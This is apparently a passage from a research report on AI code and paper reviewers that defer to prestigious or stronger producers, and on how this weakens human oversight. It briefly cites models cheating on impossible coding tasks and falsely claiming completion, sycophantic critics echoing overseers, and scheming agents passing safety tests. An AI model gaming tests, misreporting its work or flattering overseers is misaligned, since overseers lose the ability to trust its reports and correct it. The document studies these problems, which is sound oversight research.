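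A colleague's approval can make an overseer relax as well, so supporters of human parity can fairly ask whether an AI critic's approval is any worse. Developers don't accept whatever AI reviewers propose. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that they adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers, though the AI suggestions may have been worse. The figures also cover only suggestions, and an engineer who dismisses most of a critic's comments could still feel reassured when it makes none.

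### What developers do with an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this sequence with 29 developers, who reviewed small programs containing 48 planted issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs. The developers reviewed the code from scratch, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a review that listed every planted issue. They believed this complete review was also automatic. Each condition had 24 reviews.

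| Starting point | Planted issues reported (median) | All issues reported (average) | Different lines commented on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who used them reported 50%. They would have reported about 71% if they had included every planted issue in the reviews and found half of the rest, since they found half of the issues when working alone.

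GPT-4 may have found the same easy issues the developers would have found anyway, in which case its review added little but did no harm. But developers who received the review also concentrated on the lines it had marked, while those who started from scratch commented on a wider range of code. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the review biased where people looked. The experiment is too small to determine how much this reduced the number of issues they found. By a rough calculation from the researchers' regression, the true share of planted issues reported with GPT-4's help could be from 33% to 66%.

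The AI reviews also helped. Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported about four more issues per program, although two independent developers judged the issues that GPT-4 added to be less severe on average than the planted ones. The complete review helped much more, because people kept nearly all of its findings. A better critic can therefore greatly improve the final review. But if overseers report most of what the critic finds and little else, then when the critic withholds a flag because of a senior's name, often nobody will report the flaw.

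Developers with an AI review were no more confident than the others, so the final step of the sequence did not appear. They also saved no time, because they had to check whether the AI's comments were right.

Evidence from real workplaces is similarly mixed. Yang and colleagues describe an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained about faulty and irrelevant ones. The pull requests took longer to close on average.

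AI feedback on human reviews has a clearer benefit in academic peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews for the conference ICLR 2025. Of the reviewers who received automated feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and raters who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative. These reviewers had already formed a view of the paper before the AI commented, so it couldn't steer their first reading.

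Kim, Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Which policy applied made almost no difference to scores, acceptance rates or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. These results are reassuring about light assistance but are weak evidence about critics, because even the permissive policy prohibited asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a use it did not allow.

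People may also come to trust AI reviewers more. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about the AI reviews at AAAI-26, with 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure accuracy, but people are probably more reassured when a critic with a good reputation finds no problems.

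### Rising confidence in wrong answers

Tufano and colleagues found no rise in confidence, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) did in *Confirmation Bias*, an experiment on people checking an AI's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

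Participants stated their confidence before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they saw it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions of questions to investigate when checking its answer. Participants who received these suggestions got 73% of answers right, compared with 74% for the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

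After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer as they see more evidence. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. It could also be partly due to misleading sources, if GPT-4 tended to fail on questions where the easiest material to find online supported the wrong answer.

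One participant found nothing online that disputed GPT-4's wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." An overseer who treats a clean review as proof of sound code makes the same inference. In both cases, how much the lack of objections should reassure someone depends on how thorough the search was.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, also describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5. The model's direct answers were again right 75% of the time. People who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. The arguments did make people more accurate when the model's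 direct answer was wrong, and less inclined to move towards that answer.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer had been wrong, fewer than the half expected from random guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's responses, pieced together the answer from several exchanges, or both. People can therefore sometimes catch an AI's errors by questioning it.

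These results seem to conflict with the 2022 experiment from Anthropic, in which people who talked to an unreliable assistant did better than people or the assistant alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts to find out why. On a test of general and specialist knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one. They were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

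A person who answers the questions they know and defers to a model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, even if nobody checks the model's answers. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 75% of them and 75% of the other 60. The person gets 40 right alone and 45 by deferring, for a total of 85, while the model alone scores 75. If another model also scored 75 but got all 40 of the person's questions right, it would be right on only 35 of the other 60, and the pair would score 75, the same as the model alone. The gain comes from the person knowing things the model doesn't, so it disappears once the model knows them too.

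The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also can't explain the gains on the 2022 experiment's other task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. But the strategy would be easy to adopt in code review. An engineer could check the code they know well and rely on the critic elsewhere. The critic's misses in unfamiliar code would then go undetected.

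Both experiments used models that are now old and participants who were mostly not experts. Expert overseers might be harder to mislead, but current models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Ten people who did the main experiment's research without AI averaged 73% correct, about the same as those who saw GPT-4's answers. This group is too small to show that the answers were useless, but its results don't suggest that the answers helped.

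### Four ratings of one paper

Reading the same critique could also make overseers' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a small feasibility study in which ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. Four researchers read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 on ICLR's scale, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

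Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four new reviewers near the borderline. But the researchers chose this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without an AI critique.

The original reviewers also gave their ratings after the authors had replied to criticism, while the new reviewers saw no reply, and only two of them opened the paper. With four people, one paper and no comparison group, the study gives reason to test for anchoring but doesn't show that it happened. All four found the task easier than a normal review, and three thought it improved their output.

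### When the overseer speaks first

An overseer can also influence the critic. If an engineer writes that a change looks fine and the critic agrees out of sycophancy, the engineer may take the reply as independent confirmation. A review that reports no problems could make the engineer confident enough to state an opinion in the first place, which the critic then repeats.

In the medical exam experiment by Mammen and colleagues, a physician's endorsement of wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy by 36 points, which gives some idea of how strong this effect could be. But the model did not report to the physician, and it was answering questions rather than criticising someone's work. A direct test of sycophancy should include an overseer who doubts the code as well as one who approves of it, because a sycophantic critic might invent flaws for a doubtful overseer, which would increase false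 alarms rather than misses.

An early opinion might also affect a critic's later judgements. In the *Nature* study, Kim and colleagues had a model assess many criticisms of each paper in a single conversation. Several AI reviewers of one paper had raised similar concerns about whether its single-cell results would replicate. The model rated all these concerns significant, with nearly identical reasoning, while the scientists consistently considered them only marginally significant. Kim and colleagues think the model settled on a judgement early and then reused it. No one had given the model an opinion beforehand, but if an overseer's remark had the same effect, one reassurance at the start could affect every later finding.

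Models don't always side with people, however. Wang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to look for problems in the four original reviews of the paper, and it found at least one in each. A critic may be more willing to disagree when asked to examine a human opinion than when the person in charge offers that opinion as a comment, but four anonymous reviews are too little evidence to confirm this.

### Information cascades

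People can follow each other into a mistake even if none of them is biased. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this as an information cascade, in which people reasonably ignore their own evidence because of what others have already decided.

Suppose several reviewers, one after another, judge a piece of work that is equally likely to be flawed or sound. Each reviewer forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier reviewers' verdicts but not their impressions.

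1. The first reviewer has only their own impression and follows it.
2. The second reviewer follows their own impression if it matches the first verdict. If it doesn't, the two cancel out, and the reviewer tosses a coin.
3. If the first two verdicts agree, they outweigh the third reviewer's impression, so the third reviewer copies them whatever their own impression is.
4. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the later verdicts add no information.

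The chance that the first two reviewers are both wrong is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5%. If they disagree, the process effectively starts again with the next two. A long line of reviewers ends up in a wrong cascade about 25% of the time. If 11 reviewers judged the work independently and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

A cascade can start with just two reviewers, the critic and the overseer, if the critic is more accurate. Suppose the critic's verdict is right 80% of the time and the overseer's own impression is right 70% of the time. If the overseer knows nothing else, their best policy is always to copy the critic. The pair is then right 80% of the time, the same as the critic alone, so the human's approval adds no accuracy. The producer's reputation can also be counted twice, if the critic clears the work partly because of it and the overseer then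 relies on it again.

Cascades form because people see verdicts without the evidence behind them, and a critic can often supply that evidence. For example, an engineer could test CriticGPT's claim that a path check would accept a similarly named directory, instead of taking it on trust. A clean review gives the engineer nothing comparable to test, so cascades are a greater danger when the critic reports no flaws.

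### Can a good overseer correct for deference?

One could argue that deference does little harm if the overseer knows about it, because a good overseer will trust the critic less where it defers. The right correction is to multiply the odds of a flaw by the likelihood ratio of the critic's verdict. For either verdict, a clean review or a flag, this ratio is the share of flawed items that receive it divided by the share of sound items that receive it.

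The table applies this to the invented critic introduced at the start. That critic flagged 80% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones under a junior's name, and 60% and 4% under a senior's. The table assumes that 5% of items are flawed, whoever wrote them.

| Name on the work | Critic's report | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Clean | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| Senior | Clean | 0.42 | 2.1% |
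| Junior | Flag | 8 | 30% |
| Senior | Flag | 15 | 44% |

After a clean review, the senior's code carries almost twice the risk of the junior's. A flag against the senior's code is also more serious, because the critic needed stronger evidence to raise it. An overseer who knew this would look harder at senior engineers' code after a clean review and take flags against it more seriously, whereas a deferential overseer tends to do the opposite.

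To make this correction, the overseer needs to know how often the critic catches flaws and raises false alarms under each kind of label. These rates can change with the prompt, the language of the instructions and the kind of work, as the tests of Gemini and Qwen suggested. They can also change whenever the developer updates the critic, so the overseer may not have several years to learn its habits, as an engineer might with a colleague who never challenges the chief architect.

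Overseers also learn slowly from experience because they don't see the flaws that they and the critic both miss. Suppose the invented critic reviews 1,000 changes by seniors and 1,000 by juniors, and every flaw eventually comes to light. On average, 20 of the 932 clean reviews of seniors' code would turn out to be wrong, compared with 10 of the 865 for juniors. That difference would not be statistically significant, even though the critic misses twice as many flaws under a senior's name. A label-swap test would reveal the deference much faster.

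A general warning is unlikely to be enough. Participants in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, but not where, and they still became more confident in its mistakes. Even an overseer with exact figures can't recover the flags the critic withheld, and can only search senior engineers' code more thoroughly, which takes time the critic was supposed to save.

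## Critics reviewing work from stronger models

An overseer can partly correct for a critic's deference, but some deference may not need correcting. A model that is better at a task than its critic usually makes fewer mistakes than a weaker model would, so knowing which model did the work helps the critic judge how likely mistakes are. The best objection to the stricter standard is that a critic would be wrong to ignore this information.

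### When trusting the better producer is rational

A critic can use Bayes' rule to weigh its own evidence, just as an overseer uses it to weigh the critic's verdicts. The critic multiplies the odds of a flaw (the chance of a flaw divided by the chance of no flaw) by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a critic notices an oddity in a piece of code that is ten times as common in flawed code as in sound code, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. The critic's conclusion should also depend on how often the producer makes mistakes.

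| Share of the producer's work with a flaw | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (weaker model) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 2% (stronger model) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 17% |

If the critic flags only code that is more likely than not to be flawed, it will flag the weaker model's code and pass the stronger model's on the same evidence. This is deference by definition, but it is also sensible, because 83 out of 100 flags raised on that evidence against the stronger model would be false alarms.

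Rational deference can be very large. To reach a 50% chance of a flaw, the critic needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 against the weaker model and 49 against the stronger one. In the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, evidence exactly at the threshold c has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′c), so the best threshold is:

c = −ln(odds before) / d′

For the invented critic with a d′ of 2.12, this gives a threshold of 0.65 for the weaker model and 1.83 for the stronger one. The critic then catches 66% of the weaker model's flaws and 22% of the stronger model's, a deference of 0.44. The threshold moves by 1.18 standard deviations, about as much as the finance reviewers' threshold moved between an early-career researcher and a Nobel laureate. This critic would score very badly on a label-swap test, even though it makes the fewest possible errors on real work.

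The formula can also be used to estimate what difference in error rates would justify an observed shift in threshold. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's threshold moved by about 0.25 between code labeled "beginner" and code labeled "expert", with a d′ of about 1.3. That shift is right if a beginner's odds of being wrong are 1.4 times an expert's. The real ratio is probably higher, so GPT-4o may have trusted experts less than a perfectly rational reviewer would. Its deference still reduced its accuracy in the experiment, where half the solutions were wrong regardless of label.

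The overseer may not lose much either. The table shows what happens to 1,000 pieces of work from each model when the critic uses these thresholds.

| Producer | Flaws | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 200 | 132 | 68 | 35 |
| Stronger model | 20 | 4 | 16 | 2 |

The critic misses most of the stronger model's flaws, but that model makes so few that far fewer get through than from the weaker model. If the critic applied the lower threshold to both models, it would catch about 9 more of the stronger model's flaws and raise about 40 more false alarms. Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the 50% cut-off treats them as equally bad.

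### Counting a reputation twice

These calculations leave the decision to the critic. In practice, an overseer makes it, and the overseer already knows who produced the work.

Suppose an engineer knows that 2% of the stronger model's code is flawed, and has read that the critic catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound code. A clean review then has a likelihood ratio of 0.22, which lowers the chance of a flaw to about 0.5%. But if the critic found the oddity described above and did not report it, the chance given that evidence is 17%, nearly forty times as high. The model's reputation was counted twice, first in the critic's decision not to flag the code and again in the engineer's starting estimate of 2%.

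The error is this large only when the critic found something and withheld it. Across all the clean reviews the critic gives the stronger model, the true chance of a flaw is about 1.6%. The chance was 2% before the review, so a clean review is almost worthless, although the engineer believes it has removed more than three-quarters of the risk.

An overseer who knew the critic's true catch rate for this producer could correct estimates of how many flaws remain on average, but couldn't tell which clean reviews omitted a concern. The critic should therefore report the evidence and leave the prior, the chance of a flaw before anyone examines the work, to the overseer. For example, it could report that a path check accepts a similarly named directory and say how often such findings are real bugs, regardless of who wrote the code.

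When a critic reports a probability, an engineer can end up discounting the same concern twice. A critic that writes "17% chance of a flaw" has already taken the producer's record into account, but the engineer may then lower that estimate again, reasoning that the producer is rarely wrong.

The argument applies equally to a human colleague who keeps quiet about a doubt because the author is usually right, so it doesn't by itself justify holding AI critics to a stricter standard. But a developer can specify what an AI critic's report must contain, and it is harder to make a colleague disclose private doubts.

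The critic should use the prior itself in two situations. One is when it acts alone, for instance as an automatic gate that blocks code overnight. A gate that catches 80% of flaws, has a 10% false alarm rate and ignores the producer's record will block 16 flawed and 98 sound changes out of 1,000 from the stronger model. Nobody applies the record afterwards, so the gate should do it, preferably with a measured flaw rate instead of an impression based on the model's name.

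The other case is when the overseer can't weigh the evidence. A hurried engineer who reads that an oddity is "ten times as common in flawed code" may conclude that the code is ten times as likely to be flawed as sound. That would mean a 91% chance of a flaw, but the correct figure for the stronger model is 17%. An overseer who doesn't understand the work may also be unable to tell a strong criticism from a weak one. In such cases, the critic could report its evidence and its overall estimate separately, and state the flaw rate it assumed, so that the overseer can see that the estimate already accounts for the model's record.

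### Where the producer's good record comes from

A critic can rationally defer to a stronger model only if it has a reliable estimate of how often that model's work is flawed. People usually base this estimate on the flaws reviewers have caught, so it will be too low if the stronger model's flaws are also harder to catch.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that this may happen when AI agents do safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is safe. The plan produces an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

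Their argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of task. "Crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, have answers that experts can agree on. "Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model, have no clear criteria, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. Human researchers also make errors on fuzzy tasks, and further experiments usually correct them. But in safety research, a company could release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

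Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch than people's. The most important for a critic is optimisation for approval. Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of, which removes the errors that judges notice and leaves the rest.

A review record can become distorted when training removes mainly the obvious flaws. Suppose a model's work contains 80 obvious flaws and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. If training then removes 90% of the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones, 8 obvious flaws and 20 subtle ones remain.

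| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reviewers catch | 74 | 9 |
| Flaws reviewers miss | 26 | 19 |
| All flaws | 100 | 28 |

The number of flaws in the model's work has fallen by 72%, but the number that escape review has fallen by only about a quarter. Someone who counted only the caught flaws would think the model had become eight times as reliable. It deserves more trust than before, but much less than its record suggests, and a critic that reviewed it less strictly because of that record would be even more likely to miss the remaining flaws.

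A model's good record on ordinary work may also not carry over to difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and the researchers accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. But a company is likely to give its strongest model its hardest problems, so a flaw rate of 2% on routine code might reveal little about the work where a critic matters most.

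Two of the other reasons concern large bodies of research. Agents can produce far more papers than people, so reviewers may have to hurry. The papers may also share errors, because agents with the same weights and training data wrote them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the claim that a new agent is safe but depend on the same assumption.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming, and each of the ten papers describes a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%. If there is also a 10% chance that the tests' shared assumption is false, in which case any agent would pass every test, the chance of scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. A critic that was lenient towards all ten papers because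 of their producer's reputation would add another shared weakness.

The remaining reasons are that agents may make mistakes that no person would make, and may use arguments that people can't follow. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

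### What unfamiliar mistakes mean for a critic

The argument by Bowkis and colleagues is about producers, and they report no experiment comparing how often reviewers catch human and AI errors. The argument also has mixed implications for critics.

When the model producing the work and its critic are both trained on the same judges' approval, the producing model learns to make the mistakes those judges overlook. This supports the claim that critics and overseers share blind spots.

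The claim that AI critics may defer as much as human reviewers do is weaker for mistakes that people wouldn't make. A human reviewer may miss such a mistake because it is unfamiliar, while a critic might recognise it as typical of a model. The critic could also miss it because it would have made the same one, as when AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. That failure would come from a blind spot the critic shares with the model it is reviewing, and would have little to do with the overseer's habits.

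If people miss nearly all the flaws, it hardly matters whether the critic misses the same ones. Suppose a human overseer misses 95% of the flaws in a stronger model's research. If the critic misses 50%, between 45% and 50% get past both, depending on the overlap. If the critic would miss only 20% without deferring, at most 20% would get past both. Deference does more harm here than in the earlier examples because the overseer catches so few of the flaws that the critic lets through. As stronger models write more of the work, more of it will carry the trusted label.

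When humans catch few flaws, the human-parity standard can also reject a critic that catches far more. Suppose an expert catches only 5% of flaws under a weak producer's name, while a critic catches 60% under that name and 50% under a strong producer's. The critic fails the standard because its catch rate drops by 10 percentage points and the expert's can drop by at most 5, even though the critic catches at least ten times as many flaws. For work that people can barely review, it makes more sense to measure how many flaws get past both the critic and the overseer than to compare the critic's deference with a human's.

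### Persuasive advisers

An overseer who can't check the work directly has to judge the arguments about it, and a stronger model may argue better whether or not it is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking judges questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read. Each question had one correct and one plausible wrong answer. In one condition, a single model that had read the story argued for one of the answers, and half the time it was the wrong one. In the other, two such models argued for opposite answers. The table shows how often judges chose correctly with the most persuasive models.

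| Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. With a single adviser, this made GPT-4-Turbo's judgements less accurate, because advisers improved more when they argued for the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. With two opposing advisers, more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate.

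A critic that withholds a criticism because the producer is stronger leaves the overseer with one adviser instead of two. The results suggest that this weakens oversight, and weakens it more as producers become more persuasive. They don't measure deference, though. The researchers varied how persuasive the advisers were, but didn't tell the judges that one was more capable or prestigious than another.

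The opposing advisers in the main comparison were also copies of the same model. A critic arguing against a stronger model has a harder task. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the model defending the correct answer had argued poorly, usually by choosing the wrong quotations. A weak critic might therefore find a real flaw and still lose the argument.

Software helped the judges by checking whether quotations came from the story, so they could trust a verified quotation whoever presented it. Khan and colleagues expect that debate would work much less well without such a tool, since a model could invent a story to suit its answer. In code review, a test that makes the program fail can provide similar evidence, because an engineer can run it without deciding whether the producer or the critic is the better programmer.

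### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Mathematicians had to decide how much to trust a model that appeared to be stronger than most reviewers.

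Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Readers have to check the remaining main results themselves.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn papers belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs.

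The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, close to the stronger model's flaw rate in the example. But that figure includes only problems that people found within days, some of them minor, so a critic would be wrong to use it as a prior for the unverified papers.

thezvi makes the case for trust. Many mathematicians would love to catch the model in a mistake, so if its checking were poor, they would have found many more errors by now. This is a reasonable inference, but its strength depends on how much of the work people have really examined. Roughly 216 of the 372 families would have no Lean proof if the 42% applies evenly. If 1% of those were fatally flawed and experts had thoroughly checked half, they would be expected to find about one. They would also be expected to find about one if 10% were flawed and they had checked only a twentieth.

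There is reason to doubt that experts had checked half. According to Infobae, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and considered seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the results that Lean had not checked.

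It would also help to know who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts. If outsiders found the error within a day, that supports the view that public scrutiny is working. If OpenAI found it, we learn little about how closely anyone else has read the papers.

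Earlier results show how much the track record can change between models. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently gave proofs for all ten, and that two were correct. A reviewer starting from that record would expect most AI proofs to be wrong.

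The October results look far more reliable, which supports the premise that stronger producers make fewer errors. But the comparison isn't fair, because the challenge counted every attempt, while OpenAI left out thousands of problems its model failed to solve. The reliability of the published set depends partly on how well OpenAI separated successes from failures. A reviewer should base its prior on the whole process, including this filtering, because the same model's unfiltered output could be much worse.

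A reputation can attract scrutiny as well as discourage it. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The papers were read because they carried OpenAI's name. It seems reasonable for a critic to use a producer's record to decide which work to examine first, as long as the record doesn't affect what the critic reports.

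At least one weaker model criticised the stronger model's work. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, describes what happened when its writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's release. The model called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it without a full expert audit. The article doesn't establish whether the model was right.

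A critic's refusal to defer may be weak evidence of a flaw. If GPT-5.6 Sol condemned every flawed proof and also nine in ten correct ones, its condemnation would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. To learn from the criticism, an overseer would need to know how the model responds to surprising but correct proofs, or to see a specific step that fails. The human reviewers were not much better placed. The writer's senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

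### What a formal proof leaves for the critic

Deference about the logical steps is no longer a concern for the results with Lean proofs. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so neither the critic nor the overseer has to rely on the producer's record for that part of the work.

Reviewers still have to check that the formal proof establishes what the paper claims. A month before the October release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper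 because Lean had certified the result would have been reading an argument that Lean never checked.

A formal proof can also establish less than an announcement suggests. Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post from after the release of the Lean code, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence. Under the official problem description, this form doesn't count as a solution unless the proof also establishes further properties.

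Bowkis and colleagues use mathematical proof as an example of a crisp task. Checking the steps of a proof fits that description, but deciding whether a formal statement means what its producer claims takes judgement, and a trusted name can still influence both the critic's and the overseer's decision. A critic that reported only that the Yang–Mills code passed Lean's check would have told the overseer nothing about the disputed point. To be useful, it would have had to compare the theorem in the code with the wording of the prize problem and report any difference, however good the model's record.

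## Methods for reducing deference, their costs and how to test them

A critic can defer less by ignoring the source label or by lowering its threshold for flagging any work. A lower threshold produces more flags, which take overseers a lot of time to review, and the label can still influence the critic as much as before.

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 items, 20 of them flawed. It detects 50% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound items. Its developer then makes it stricter, and it now detects 80% of the flaws but wrongly flags 15% of the sound items.

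| Critic | Flaws found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Stricter | 16 | 147 | 10% |

The stricter critic finds 6 more flaws and raises 98 more false alarms. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each flag, finding each extra flaw takes more than four hours of checking. This estimate is optimistic because, judging by the figures, the critic also became slightly better at telling flawed work from sound work. If its threshold were the only thing that had changed, detecting 80% of the flaws would have meant about 207 false alarms.

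Removing only the label's effect can do much less harm to accuracy. The invented critic described at the start flagged 80% of flawed and 10% of sound items under a junior's name, and 60% and 4% under a senior's. Suppose juniors and seniors each produce half of the 1,000 items and half of the 20 flaws. The critic then finds 14 flaws and raises about 69 false alarms. With a single threshold for everyone, set to keep the number of false alarms the same, it would still find about 14 flaws, but more of them than before would be in seniors' code.

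That change helps if the overseer also trusts seniors. If the overseer misses 50% of flaws in seniors' code and 20% in juniors', joint misses would fall from 2.4 to about 2.0 per 1,000 items, with no increase in false alarms.

A developer can tell which change a remedy made by checking the critic's false alarms on sound items. If false alarms rise under both labels, the critic has become stricter in general. If they rise under the senior's name and fall under the junior's, the label now influences the critic less.

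### Reviewers that reject correct code

Some AI reviewers are already too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked whether each program met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that the models rejected in the largest of the three task sets.

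| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Asking for both an explanation and a fix made all five models reject more correct programs on all three sets of tasks. Asking for an explanation alone made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter but Mistral more lenient. These results show that developers can't rely on a model to judge more carefully when it has to justify itself, though many expect it to.

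The longest prompt reduced the number of buggy programs that models accepted, but it often made them reject many more correct ones. In the largest set, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs when it gave only a verdict and almost none with the longest prompt, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. The request for a fix made Claude more likely to reject code but no better at telling correct programs from buggy ones. Claude's sensitivity (d′) was 1.29 with both the shortest and the longest prompt.

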